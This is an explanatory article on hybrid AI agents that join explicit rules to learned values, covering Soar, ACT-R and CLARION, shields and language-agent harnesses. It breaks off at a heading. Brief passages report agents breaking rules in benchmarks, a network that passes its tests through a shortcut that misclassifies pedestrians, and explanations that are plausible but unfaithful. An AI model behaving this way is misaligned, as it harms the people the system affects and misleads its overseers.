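# Symbolic rules and learned values in agent design: the case for and against hybrids

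## What rules and learned values are, and what the dispute is about

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Designers can give an agent knowledge by writing explicit rules, such as "if the door ahead leads to a stairwell, do not go through it". They can also let the agent learn numerical values from experience, such as an estimate of how well deliveries tend to go when it takes a particular corridor. Many agents use both, and researchers have disagreed for decades about whether combining them is worthwhile.

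A wheeled robot delivers mail in an office building. Its builders give it a rule against entering the stairwell, because a single fall would wreck it. They write no rules about corridors, since they cannot predict which ones will be crowded and when. Instead, the robot keeps a number for each corridor and adjusts it after every trip. When a job comes in, the robot rules out any route through the stairwell and uses the numbers to choose among the rest.

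A learned value, or utility, is an estimate of how much reward follows from a choice, not an ethical principle. Reward is the score that the designers attach to outcomes, such as 100 points for a delivery and minus one for every second on the way.

In *Situation-Dependent Learning for Interleaved Planning and Robot Execution*, Haigh (1998) describes the planning and learning software of one such robot, Xavier, which worked in an office building at Carnegie Mellon University. A symbolic planner worked out the order of errands, and a path planner chose routes by the expected cost of each stretch of the map. Xavier's worst stretch was a lobby with food carts, crowds, and tables that its sonar could hardly detect. The route across it was short but very slow at lunchtime. The software compared records of past trips with features such as the time of day, and Haigh illustrates the result with a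 rule that gives the lobby a high cost between noon and 1:30 and a low cost otherwise. A cost is a learned value with the sign reversed, so the software already combined rules and learned values to some extent, learning the numbers from experience and attaching them to if-then conditions that a person can read.

### The basic terms

A production rule is an if-then rule that applies when its conditions match the agent's current situation. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) credits the AI pioneer Allen Newell with popularizing systems of such rules to describe how people solve problems. The "then" part can change something in the world, add a conclusion to memory, or propose an action for other rules to evaluate.

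A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories, decision procedures and learning mechanisms on which many agents can be built. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, stresses that the architecture contains nothing about any particular task. Soar agents that control robots run on the same software as those that play computer games, and differ only in their knowledge.

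Reinforcement learning means learning from reward which actions to take. Nobody shows the agent the right answer; it tries things and keeps score. In the simplest version, each choice has a value V, and after seeing the reward G that followed, the agent moves V a small step towards it:

V ← V + α(G − V)

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a corridor's value is −60, counting only seconds lost, and today's trip takes 100 seconds. With α at 0.1, the new value is −60 + 0.1 × (−100 + 60), or −64. The value changes a lot only after many bad trips, such as a month of them. G covers everything that follows, not just the next moment, so a fast corridor that leads straight into the lunchtime lobby ends up with a poor value.

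An agent's policy determines which action it takes in each situation. The mail robot's policy consists of the stairwell rule and the corridor numbers. In a purely learned agent, training produces the whole mapping from input to action, usually as one neural network, a large set of simple, connected numerical units whose connection strengths are adjusted during training. A purely learned mail robot would turn camera images into wheel commands. It would stay out of the stairwell only if training had happened to produce that habit, and nobody could find the stairwell rule as a separate line in the network. A hybrid agent depends on both explicit symbolic structure and numbers that come from data or reward.

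### Four arrangements that share the name "hybrid"

The word "hybrid" is used loosely. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, sorted 84 architectures and found that hybrids were the largest group, but only 34 of the 84 had been labelled by their own makers. Classifications differ even for the two best-known cases, ACT-R and Soar. The makers of ACT-R call it a hybrid and the makers of Soar did not call theirs one, while other surveys classify both as symbolic. In the neighbouring field of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbols, the computer scientist Henry Kautz distinguished six types. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that several rival schemes have appeared since and that none is generally accepted. The argument about agents requires distinguishing four arrangements.

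In the oldest group of hybrids, the agent uses learned numbers to rank explicit rules or the actions that rules propose. Soar, ACT-R and CLARION all do this in some form. The rules supply the options, and when there are several, the agent chooses among them based on experience. Xavier is close to this group.

A neural network can also provide the input to a symbolic planner. The network turns camera images into statements such as "the cup is on the table", and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), for example, a model trained on images and text explores a scene and describes the starting state. A search then finds a plan using written conditions for when each action is possible. Fairly small models working this way did substantially better than larger ones that chose actions directly from visual input.

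The third arrangement lets a learned policy choose actions and puts a rule-based check, called a shield, on its output. A shielded mail robot might drive by neural network, while a separate program blocks any wheel command that would take it into the stairwell. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) draws a useful distinction between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. A penalty for entering the stairwell only encourages compliance, because the robot may still enter if doing so leads to enough reward. A shield enforces compliance, but only as well as the sensors allow. If the vision system mistakes the stairwell for a cupboard, the shield will let the robot drive in.

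The last arrangement puts a language model inside ordinary program code. This surrounding program, or harness, gives the model tools, memory, checks and control flow. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) observes that the harness increasingly defines what a language agent is. How much the program decides varies greatly. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) proposes a strict form for regulated business, in which a symbolic model of the process determines the next step and the language model only works out how to do it. In looser designs, the language model picks the next step.

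In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a hybrid of this last kind. He points to a file in its leaked source code with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, and considers its nested if-then statements classical symbolic AI. That label is open to dispute, because ordinary software is also full of conditionals and every language model in use runs inside some ordinary software. If any if-then statement makes an agent a hybrid, hardly any agents are purely learned, and there is little left to dispute. Counting branches also cannot settle the harder question of how much of the agent's competence comes from the code.

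Some of Kautz's types fit none of the four arrangements because they use rules only to shape a neural network's training. Once training ends, no separate rule remains to read or enforce, so for most purposes these systems belong with the purely learned ones.

Evidence about one way of combining rules and learned values seldom applies to another. For example, a proof that a shield blocks a forbidden action doesn't show whether ranking rules by learned numbers speeds up learning, and a month of good results from coding agents adds little support for Soar.

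### What "reliable" can mean

Defenders of hybrids often call them more reliable, which can mean at least four things. The simplest is a higher average success rate. Haigh reports that Xavier reached its destination in 3,060 of the 3,245 navigation requests it attempted between December 1995 and August 1997, or 94%.

Requiring success on every repeated attempt is a much stricter standard. If attempts are independent, the chance that all k succeed is the single-attempt rate raised to the power k, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) sets out. A robot with Xavier's record making twenty trips a day would complete them all on fewer than one day in three, since 0.943 to the twentieth power is about 0.31. *τ-bench* (2024), a test using simulated customer service, introduced this measure for language-model agents under the name pass^k.

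Real attempts are not independent draws, and they can depart far from independence. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports twenty attempts by each model at each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of attempts, and it succeeded all twenty times on 46.89% of the tasks. If every attempt had carried an independent 58% chance of success, it would have succeeded all twenty times on only about one task in 50,000. The model's failures are therefore concentrated on particular tasks, and it is dependable on many of the others. By contrast, the Chinese model Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of tasks but all twenty times on only 17.60%.

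Explicit rules should help most with this second property, since a fixed rule always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, as a program with a mistaken rule may well do.

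A third matter is how an agent behaves when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models while rewording the instructions, making tools fail and renaming data fields. Most models coped well with broken tools and renamed fields, but many did poorly when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. A rule can help or hurt in such cases, depending on how it is worded. If a renovation adds doors to an office, a robot can still follow "never enter a stairwell", but "never enter the third door on the left" may now refer to a different door.

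The fourth property is never doing a forbidden thing. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. In their tests, the newest models broke rules markedly less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare but still happened. They also found that two years of gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in overall reliability. This is some evidence against waiting for better models to fix the problem, but it is not evidence for hybrids in particular, because the team ran each benchmark with a single harness and so could not measure the effect of more structure.

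Authors disagree about which of these properties "reliability" refers to. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), for instance, defines it only as reproducible success over repeated runs. The properties can also conflict. A shield that blocks the mail robot from every doorway will keep it off the stairs but also stop it from delivering any mail.

### What "explainable" can mean

Suppose someone asks why the mail robot took the long way round. A log might show that the lobby had a cost of 140, the east corridor had a cost of 90, and no rule excluded either. If those numbers produced the choice, the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what caused the behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and notes that either can exist without the other. A second program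 could learn to write fluent reasons for the robot's choices with no access to how the robot made them. The paper's example of where this would do real damage is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation that does not match the model's reasoning.

Whether a person can use an explanation is a separate question from whether it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that an explanation should be judged by how well the user understands the model's reasoning, not by how convincing it is. A complete record of ten thousand rule firings would be perfectly faithful, but a mailroom supervisor could not use it.

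Hybrids have a natural advantage in faithfulness, but only for part of the agent. Marra and colleagues note that the explanation is faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but does not account for how a neural network produced the symbols. They describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both require the same action, the network can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still pass every test that checks only whether the car stops. If someone then reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights, the vehicle could hit a pedestrian while the trace of rules shows no error.

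### The two claims

The case for hybrids starts with what designers already know. Making the agent learn it by trial is slow and, with stairwells, dangerous. Laird explains that in Soar, learned numbers influence a choice only where other knowledge leaves it open, which can make learning much faster and lower the risk of harmful behaviour. Designers can also inspect, correct and enforce the explicit rules, whereas no amount of reward can guarantee that an agent will follow them. Marcus makes the strongest claim, that Claude Code owes its advance to its symbolic parts and not to scale, but in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* he calls the hybrid approach "not a panacea" and only a starting point.

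Critics answer that the drawbacks of hand-built structure outweigh its benefits. Somebody has to write the rules, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos confirm that a symbolic architecture needs a lot of work on its initial knowledge before it can do anything. Any mistakes the rule writers make also end up in the system. Marra and colleagues, who are sympathetic to hybrids, accept that wrong or overly strict constraints can make a system worse. In robotics, *Neuro-Symbolic Control with Large Language Models for Language-Guided Spatial Tasks* (2025) says that planners joined to learned controllers typically depend on handcrafted symbols, which limits their flexibility and scale. These objections draw on a historical argument, the "bitter lesson", that general methods which benefit from more computing power keep overtaking systems built on human knowledge. On this view, rules that help a weak learner will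 later hold back stronger ones.

Critics and defenders disagree about how much of an agent's competence should rest on structure that people write, and whether the right amount shrinks as learning improves. Most critics would accept a single rule about a stairwell, and defenders rarely want to write one for every corridor. Purely learned agents also have drawbacks. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that they do nothing useful until somebody trains them, and that new learning can damage what they learned before.

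The most direct test compares the same learner on the same task with and without the rules. Such experiments can measure average success and speed of learning, but the experimenters usually know the right rules in advance, which biases the results in the hybrid's favour. Proofs are almost all about forbidden actions, and they hold only while their assumptions about sensors and surroundings hold. Only studies with human users can show whether an explanation is useful. Data on human behaviour and the brain can make it likely that one successful kind of mind combines rules and learned values, but engineers need not copy that design. Theoretical arguments identify how structure could help or hinder an agent, but not the size of the effect. The claim about scale concerns decades, so it needs case histories, mainly from games and mathematics, and these have no control group. Deployed systems show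 what companies pay for when failure costs them money, although a company may keep its rules because of a regulator or because nobody has had time to remove them.

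## How Soar, ACT-R and CLARION join rules to learned values

Soar and ACT-R are the oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Soar dates from the early 1980s and is used mainly to build AI agents, while ACT-R, by the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues, is used mainly to model how people think. Ron Sun's research group built a third, CLARION, around the difference between knowledge that people can put into words and skills that they cannot. In all three, explicit rules and learned numbers both affect which action the agent chooses. The numbers are attached to operators in Soar, rules in ACT-R and actions in CLARION. This difference affects what an agent learns from a failure and how strictly a rule can constrain it.

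### Soar's decision cycle

A Soar agent keeps a description of its current situation in working memory and its know-how in production rules. Matching rules fire in parallel, whereas many rule-based systems fire only one at each step. The agent chooses only among operators, which are candidate actions or reasoning steps. Separate rules propose an operator, compare it with the alternatives and carry it out.

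Laird gives the example of building a tower of blocks at a particular spot. After the agent reads its sensors, a rule proposes moving to the table any block that sits on another block and has nothing on top of it. The rule fires once for each such block, so three blocks produce three operators. A comparison rule then rejects any operator that would move a block already in the tower. When no more rules can fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Rules that match the selected operator apply it, here by sending a command to the motors, and the cycle begins again with new input.

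A proposal lasts only as long as its conditions hold. If someone steps in front of a moving robot, the rule that proposed driving forward stops matching and the operator disappears. The programmer doesn't need to write another rule to cancel it.

For about two decades Soar had only symbolic preferences, which can reject an operator, rank it above another, declare two equal, or mark one as the best or worst available. In *Soar-RL* (2004), Nason and Laird describe symbolic processing as "inadequate (or at the very least extremely inefficient)" for handling probabilities and numeric rewards. A "better than" preference has no degrees, so to represent that one corridor is usually but not always faster than another, a symbolic agent would have to store its past trips as facts and reason about them whenever it had to choose. Nason and Laird saw the opposite weakness in reinforcement learning, which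 picks up statistical regularities well but cannot use a large body of symbolic knowledge.

Laird and Robert Wray described numeric preferences for Soar in 2003, in a paper on making simulated military behaviour more varied. Nason and Laird then enabled agents to learn the values of these preferences from reward.

### How Soar uses and adjusts the numbers

Soar considers numeric preferences only if the symbolic ones do not settle on a single operator. It adds up all the numbers that matching rules have given each remaining operator, and then draws one at random, favouring high totals. If S(i) is the total for operator i, the chance of selecting it is

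P(i) = e^(S(i)/T) / Σⱼ e^(S(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all the remaining operators. This is the Boltzmann formula, borrowed from physics, and T is the temperature. A low temperature makes the agent choose the highest total almost every time, while a high one makes its choices nearly even.

Nason and Laird illustrate the sums with an agent in a maze. One rule gives a move east −0.82 when the agent is at square C5 and its destination is A1. Another gives any move east −5 if there is a monster to the east. When both rules match, the move has a total of −5.82. Suppose the only alternative is a move north, with a total of −4. At a temperature of 1, the agent goes east about 14% of the time, and at a temperature of 10, about 45% of the time. If a symbolic preference rejects the move north, the agent always goes east, even if there is a monster there.

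After each step, Soar adjusts the numbers by a variant of SARSA, a standard learning method whose name lists what it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. If Q(s, o) is the total for operator o in situation s, the update is

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γQ(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here r is the reward for the step just taken, and Q(s′, o′) is the total for the operator the agent selects next. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The simplest form of reinforcement learning waits to see all the reward that follows a choice. SARSA uses the agent's estimate for the next choice in place of the rewards still to come, so Soar can update one cycle later and needs to store very little history.

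Soar divides each update equally among the numeric rules that contributed to the total. In the maze, a total update of −1 takes 0.5 from each of the two rules, changing −0.82 to −1.32 and −5 to −5.5. With α at 0.1, this update would mean that the reward plus the discounted next value was −15.82, which is 10 lower than the expected −5.82.

Equal division is crude because it assigns half the loss to the rule about square C5 even if the monster caused all of it. These errors tend to cancel out over many moves, because the monster rule also fires at other squares and the C5 rule also fires when no monster is nearby. Until they do, someone who reads −5.5 as the loss from meeting a monster may be misled.

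In return, what the agent learns at one square carries over to others. The monster rule applies everywhere in the maze, whereas an agent using a table with a separate entry for every combination of square and monster would have to learn the danger again at each square. In another of Nason and Laird's test worlds, one agent ended up with 3 numeric rules about the next move and 56 about the move after it. Covering every combination of the two would have taken 168 rules.

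The programmer still decides what the agent can learn values for. A Soar agent does reinforcement learning only if it has numeric rules to adjust, and if none of them refers to monsters, the agent cannot learn a value for monsters. A template can save some work by letting the programmer write one rule with variables for location, destination and direction, which Soar copies with specific values whenever the agent meets a new combination. But the programmer has to choose those three features, and Nason and Laird acknowledge that researchers did not yet understand well how to construct features automatically.

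Soar updates every numeric rule that matches the selected operator, so these rules keep learning even when symbolic preferences alone determine the choice. But if a rule always rejects an operator, the agent never gets experience of using it. A ban on stairwells is meant to prevent that experience, but if the ban is unnecessary, the agent will never gather the evidence that would show this.

### Impasses and chunking

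When the agent's rules and preferences do not determine what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a substate, a separate workspace in which the agent works on the problem using the same decision cycle. This happens if no rule proposes an operator, if the preferences do not single out one of several operators, or if the agent has selected an operator but has no rules that carry it out. Soar also uses the last case to break up large tasks. No single rule can make a robot fetch something, so selecting "fetch" opens a substate in which the robot finds the object, drives to it, picks it up and returns.

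Suppose a mail robot built in Soar could go through either the lobby or the east corridor and has no preference between them. In a substate, it can use its model of the building to imagine each move and see which brings it closer to its destination. If the corridor does, the robot creates a preference for it in the original state, which ends the impasse. This reasoning takes time, so a robot in a hurry can cut it short and choose at random.

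Chunking, Soar's form of rule compilation, saves the result as a new rule. Soar traces the new preference back through the rules that produced it to find every fact in the original state that it depended on. Those facts become the new rule's conditions, and the preference becomes its action. The robot's new rule might be "if the robot is in the mailroom, the destination is room 12 and both routes are available, prefer the east corridor". The rule omits imagined positions that existed only in the substate. On the next trip the rule fires at once and no impasse arises.

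According to Laird, the current version of chunking ensures that new rules are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. A rule can still be wrong if that reasoning used false information or left out something relevant. If the robot's map was wrong, the rule will be wrong too, and if the robot never considered the time of day, the rule will apply at all hours, even when it shouldn't.

The guarantee also requires the reasoning to give the same result every time. Choosing by numeric preferences involves a random draw, so Soar does not apply chunking to those decisions. Otherwise, one lucky draw could become a permanent rule. Laird plans to let Soar form rules from these decisions once the agent has enough experience to make the rules very likely correct. In the version he describes, from 2022, much of what an agent learns from reward therefore remains numeric instead of becoming symbolic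 rules.

In Soar, knowledge can pass more easily from reasoning to learned values than the other way. If the reasoning in a substate ends in a numeric estimate, such as an expected travel time, chunking produces a numeric rule with that estimate as its starting value. Reward then adjusts the value.

Numeric preferences also reduce how much the agent deliberates. Once both routes have them, Soar can choose one at random, so there is no tie and no substate. This saves time, but brief planning might have shown that one route was a dead end.

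### ACT-R: a number for each rule

An ACT-R agent keeps its current information in a small set of buffers, each belonging to a module such as vision, hand movement, the current goal or memory for facts. Rules test and change the contents of the buffers. Only one rule fires at a time, and ACT-R allows about 50 milliseconds for each firing. When several rules match, they compete on utility, a value attached to each rule.

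Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson, in *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, give an earlier formula for utility, U = PG − C. P is the estimated chance of reaching the goal if the rule fires, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost, usually in time. A rule with an 80% chance of reaching a goal worth 20, at a cost of 5, would have a utility of 11. This formula could not represent an outcome that was partly good, since an attempt counted as either a success or a failure. ACT-R has since replaced it with reinforcement learning, as Tamborello and Byrne note. The current update is

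U(n) = U(n−1) + α[R(n) − U(n−1)]

where U(n) is the rule's utility after its nth update. R(n) is the reward minus the number of seconds between the rule's firing and the reward. The learning rate α is 0.2 by default, according to *Utility Learning* (2020), a set of notes on ACT-R. A reward of 10 that arrives after 12 seconds therefore counts as −2, and would move a rule's utility from 0 to −0.4.

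Taatgen and colleagues describe a puzzle in which people build a stick of a given length from three others. They can "undershoot" by adding up shorter sticks, or "overshoot" by starting with a stick that is too long and subtracting from it. The model in *Utility Learning* has two rules, force-under and force-over, that always allow their respective strategies. Its decide-under and decide-over rules match only if their strategy's first stick is closer to the goal length than the other strategy's by a clear margin, given as 25 in the notes.

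Suppose the goal is 100 and the sticks are 25, 60 and 210. The 60 stick is much closer to 100 than the 210 stick, so decide-under matches, along with both force rules. Suppose also that decide-under has a utility of 6 and each force rule has a utility of 5. ACT-R adds random noise to the utilities and fires the rule with the highest result. The probability of each rule firing then follows the same formula as in Soar, with the noise setting in place of the temperature. Taatgen and colleagues use a setting of about 0.5, at which decide-under fires 79% of the time and each force rule about 11%.

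Undershooting fails here because 60 + 25 is 85 and adding another 25 gives 110, which misses the target of 100. If the failure brings a reward of 0 three seconds after decide-under fired, the effective reward is −3, and the rule's utility falls to 6 + 0.2 × (−3 − 6), or 4.2. On the next problem like this one, decide-under fires 9% of the time and each force rule 45%. If force-over then fires and succeeds (210 − 60 − 25 − 25 = 100), with a reward of 10 after three seconds, its utility rises from 5 to 5.4.

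The failure leaves the utility of force-under unchanged, even though that rule leads to the same mistake. The agent still has a 55% chance of undershooting on the second problem, because two of the three matching rules lead to it. In Soar, "undershoot" could be a single operator, and Soar would divide the loss among all the numeric rules that had contributed to its total.

ACT-R also limits how far back a reward reaches. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2021), Laird explains that a reward updates every rule that has fired since the previous reward. Suppose a delivery robot gets a small reward for collecting a parcel and a large one for delivering it. Only the small reward updates the rules that fired before the collection. In Soar, the large reward can also affect the values learned for steps before the collection over repeated trips, because each update includes the estimated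 value of the next operator.

*Introduction to ACT R* lists several learning formulas and comments that there is "no strong theory or evidence for any particular RL system". The choice of formula is partly a convention, so a good match between an ACT-R model and human behaviour only weakly supports the exact formula the model uses.

ACT-R keeps a different kind of number for facts. A fact's activation reflects how recently and how often the agent has used it, and how well it fits the current situation. The part that depends on past use is the logarithm of a sum, in which each use contributes one divided by the square root of the time since it happened. A use 4 seconds ago contributes 0.5 and one 100 seconds ago contributes 0.1. Activation affects whether the agent can recall a fact and how quickly, but it does not depend on reward. An agent may easily recall a solution that it has used often,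 even if it worked poorly.

### Production compilation

ACT-R's form of rule compilation combines two rules that fire in sequence into one. If the first rule retrieves a fact from memory and the second uses it, the new rule has the fact built in and needs no retrieval. Taatgen and colleagues show this with a simplified air traffic control task. The model starts with the written instructions stored as facts, and with general rules for looking up and carrying out instructions. One instruction is to press "enter" when the arrow points to the correct plane. Compilation combines this instruction with the lookup rule and the key-pressing rule into a single rule that presses "enter" if the arrow points to the correct plane and the right hand is free. After many such compilations, the model performs the task quickly, as an expert would, instead of slowly looking up instructions.

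Compilation can also generalise from one remembered case, which is riskier. If the model retrieves a case in which a DC10 landed successfully on the short runway in dry weather, it can produce the rule "if the plane is a DC10 and the runway is dry, take the short runway". This rule leaves out the wind, which in this task must also be below 40 knots for a DC10 to use the short runway.

Utilities offer some protection against such rules. Laird explains that a new rule starts with a low utility, which rises each time the agent produces the same rule again, so the rule replaces its parents only after many repetitions. Even then, failures in high wind would lower its utility. Soar, by contrast, uses a new chunk immediately. When researchers tried to model human learning closely in Soar, they had to change the architecture so that an agent learned a rule several times before using it.

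### CLARION: a network below and rules above

CLARION keeps its main learned values in a neural network, separate from its rules. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, describe two levels that deal with the same situation. The lower level is the neural network, which takes in what the agent senses, its goals and the contents of its working memory, and outputs a learned value for each possible action. The upper level consists of explicit rules of the form "condition → action".

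The network learns by Q-learning, a close relative of SARSA. When the agent takes action a in situation x and ends up in situation y, the error for that action is

r + γ max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)

where the maximum is over all actions b available in y. SARSA uses the value of the next action that the agent actually selects, while Q-learning uses the best one available. The error for every other action counts as zero. Training then changes the network's connections to reduce the error. Nobody can look up the −5 for a monster in such a network, because the knowledge is spread across many connections that mean little individually.

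CLARION derives some of its rules from the network's successes. If the error is above a threshold, meaning the action turned out clearly better than expected, CLARION creates a rule that links that exact situation to that action, unless it already has one. Where feedback is immediate, CLARION can instead test whether the reward exceeds a threshold. Programmers can also write fixed rules, or have CLARION generate candidates at random or in a set order and delete those that do badly.

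A rule for one exact situation is rarely useful, so CLARION tries to widen it. Wilson and colleagues use a task in which a mark repeatedly appears in one of four positions and the agent must predict its next position. After the sequence 1 2 3 2 3 4, the first rule might be "1 2 3 2 3 → 4". Widening it could give "* 2 3 2 3 → 4", where the star stands for any position, and later "* 2 * 2 3 → 4".

CLARION decides whether to widen a rule by counting positive matches (PM), where the action met the test for success, and negative matches (NM), where it did not. It compares two conditions A and B for the same action using a measure called information gain:

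IG(A, B) = log₂[(PM(A) + 1) / (PM(A) + NM(A) + 2)] − log₂[(PM(B) + 1) / (PM(B) + NM(B) + 2)]

Suppose the original rule has 7 positive matches and 1 negative, which gives 8/10 inside the logarithm. The wider version has 15 positive matches and 2 negative, which gives 16/19. The gain from widening is about 0.07, and CLARION accepts a change that doesn't make the rule worse. The original rule must also do well enough against a rule with no conditions, which would always predict 4. If a rule's advantage over the unconditional rule becomes too small, CLARION looks for a narrower condition that works better. If the narrowed rule has nothing left to match, CLARION deletes it. At the end of each episode, CLARION multiplies the counts by 0.9 so that old evidence loses weight.

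### How CLARION combines its levels

Wilson and colleagues describe several ways of combining the levels, and they give the rules very different amounts of power. One is a weighted sum. Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, give the rules a weight of 0.2 and the network 0.8. If l is 1 when a rule recommends an action and 0 otherwise, and q is the network's value for it, the action scores

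v = 0.2l + 0.8q

CLARION then applies the Boltzmann formula to the scores, here with a temperature of 0.01. An action with a supporting rule and a network value of 0.5 scores 0.60. A second action with no rule and a network value of 0.7 scores 0.56, so the agent chooses the first about 98% of the time. If the second action's network value rises to 0.8, it scores 0.64, and the agent chooses it about 98% of the time instead. A rule's support is equivalent to 0.25 of network value, so an action without a rule is favored only if its network value is more than 0.25 higher.

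Another method picks one level at random for each decision, with probabilities that can depend on each level's past success. With equal weights, a network that succeeds 90% of the time would control 60% of decisions, and a set of rules that succeeds 60% of the time would control the other 40%. A rule against entering a stairwell would then have no effect on more than half of the robot's choices. CLARION can also let a negative conclusion at the upper level veto an action, and only this method gives a prohibition the kind of force that "reject" has in Soar. Whether rules bind a CLARION agent therefore depends on which method it uses.

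### Operator, rule or action

Nason and Laird argue that attaching numbers to operators separates whether an action is possible from whether it is desirable. A proposal rule determines whether the action is possible, and any number of preferences can affect whether it is desirable. In ACT-R, a rule's conditions have to determine both. To keep an ACT-R robot out of stairwells, a programmer must add "and the door does not lead to a stairwell" to the conditions of every rule that can send it through a door, including any it may learn later. Giving those rules a low utility would not be enough, because noise gives every matching rule some chance of firing. In Soar, a single rejecting rule applies to every operator that would enter a stairwell, whichever rule proposed it. This mechanism is the basis for Laird's claim that hybrids can learn with less risk of dangerous behaviour.

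Some of their other criticisms of ACT-R are out of date. In 2004 they objected that its utilities depended on progress towards a single goal, whereas Soar could learn from any reward. The objection applied to the PG − C formula, but ACT-R now learns from reward too. Their point about credit still holds, as the unchanged force-under rule in the stick puzzle illustrates.

Where the learned value is stored also affects what a person can find out. A log of the Soar maze agent can list each rule that contributed to −5.82, along with its conditions. An ACT-R log can give the winning rule's utility, but not how much of it came from each condition. A log of CLARION's lower level can show the value of each action, but not a readable reason for it. The rules that CLARION extracts are readable, but they summarise where the network's choices succeeded, not how it made them. If the lower level chose the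 action, an explanation that cites one of those rules may be plausible but unfaithful.

An agent has even less access to its own numbers. Laird describes a "wall" in both ACT-R and Soar between the knowledge that rules can test and the numbers that the architecture maintains. An agent can notice that it keeps choosing the same corridor, but its rules can't test the utility that led to the choice. Laird suggests it may make sense to let agents read these numbers but not change them. Until agents can read them, any explanation that includes the numbers has to come from a tool outside the agent.

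### The Common Model and the spread of hybrids

Despite these differences, Soar and ACT-R are similar enough that Laird, ACT-R's Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a shared outline in 2017. They based this Common Model of Cognition on the two architectures and on Rosenbloom's Sigma. Its five parts are perception, motor control, working memory, a procedural memory for skills and a declarative memory for facts. All communication between the parts passes through working memory, except for a direct link between perception and motor control. On each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in models of human behaviour, procedural memory selects one action. Planning and language have no modules of their own and have to arise from long series of these cycles.

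In this outline, learned numbers are part of the basic design. Utility influences which action the agent selects, and activation influences which facts it recalls. Procedural learning works by adjusting utilities and compiling new rules. The outline leaves open whether the basic unit of skill is a single rule, as in ACT-R, or a collection of rules around an operator, as in Soar.

Agreement among three architectures is only modest evidence that the design is right, because their developers have read and borrowed from one another for decades. Soar, for example, took its activation formula from ACT-R. CLARION was not one of the three, and its main division is a different one, between explicit and implicit knowledge. Comparisons with brain activity offer a more independent test of the design.

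Kotseruba and Tsotsos review far more designs, covering 84 of the roughly 300 cognitive architectures they estimate exist. They chose architectures with a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. Purely symbolic designs were especially popular from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, but most new architectures since the 2000s have been hybrids.

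Hybrids are so common partly because the definition is broad. Kotseruba and Tsotsos count anything other than explicit symbols and their manipulation as sub-symbolic, including probabilities, numeric data and reinforcement learning, so adding one learned number to a rule system makes it a hybrid. They also count robots in which a symbolic planner receives the output of a separate vision module. They place ACT-R, Soar and CLARION in a more tightly integrated group, but found only eight architectures whose makers treat the integration as essential and discuss it at length. The eight include ACT-R and CLARION but not Soar.

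The count also leaves out the strongest competitors to hybrids, the deep learning systems of companies such as Google DeepMind. Kotseruba and Tsotsos excluded them because they solved particular problems and did not offer a unified model of intelligence. Their review shows that people who build cognitive architectures have come to prefer hybrids to purely symbolic designs, but it does not compare hybrids with agents that learn everything.

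## The arguments from theory for and against combining them

Hybrids are popular among people who build architectures, but that doesn't show that their reasons are good. Nason and Laird gave one of the plainest reasons for combining the two when they added learned values to Soar. They argued that an agent needs both because rules express general and relational knowledge compactly, reinforcement learning captures frequencies, and each is poor at what the other does well.

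The claim about rules is well supported. Nason and Laird describe how a Soar agent could learn about the relation "north of". One rule records in working memory that the agent is north of its destination, and one numeric template attaches learned values to moves in that situation. On a ten-by-ten grid, this relation holds for 4,500 pairs of squares, and a single value for "move south" covers them all. The case is less clear for frequencies. A programmer can attach the number 0.7 to a rule about the lunchtime lobby, but if the number comes from data, the result is already a hybrid.

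The claim about reinforcement learning has held up less well. In 2004 a typical learner used a table or a weighted sum of features, and neither could make use of a written manual. A language model can read a manual and often act on it, but there is still no guarantee that it will follow a particular instruction. This half of the argument is therefore now more about enforcing instructions than about whether a learner can take them in.

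The argument also assumes that a combination keeps the strengths of both parts. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) quotes the computer scientist William Regli, who calls the result a "two-headed beast", and reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. One difficulty is that training a network relies on estimating how much the error would fall if each connection were slightly stronger or weaker. A strict rule either fires or does not, so a slight change in its input usually makes no difference and gives no indication of which way to adjust the connections. Logic tensor networks avoid this by giving statements a truth value anywhere between 0 and 1, but a rule that is 0.9 true no longer forbids anything outright. Soar and ACT-R do not have this problem because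 they adjust their numbers directly from reward and send no error signal back through the rules.

### Systematicity

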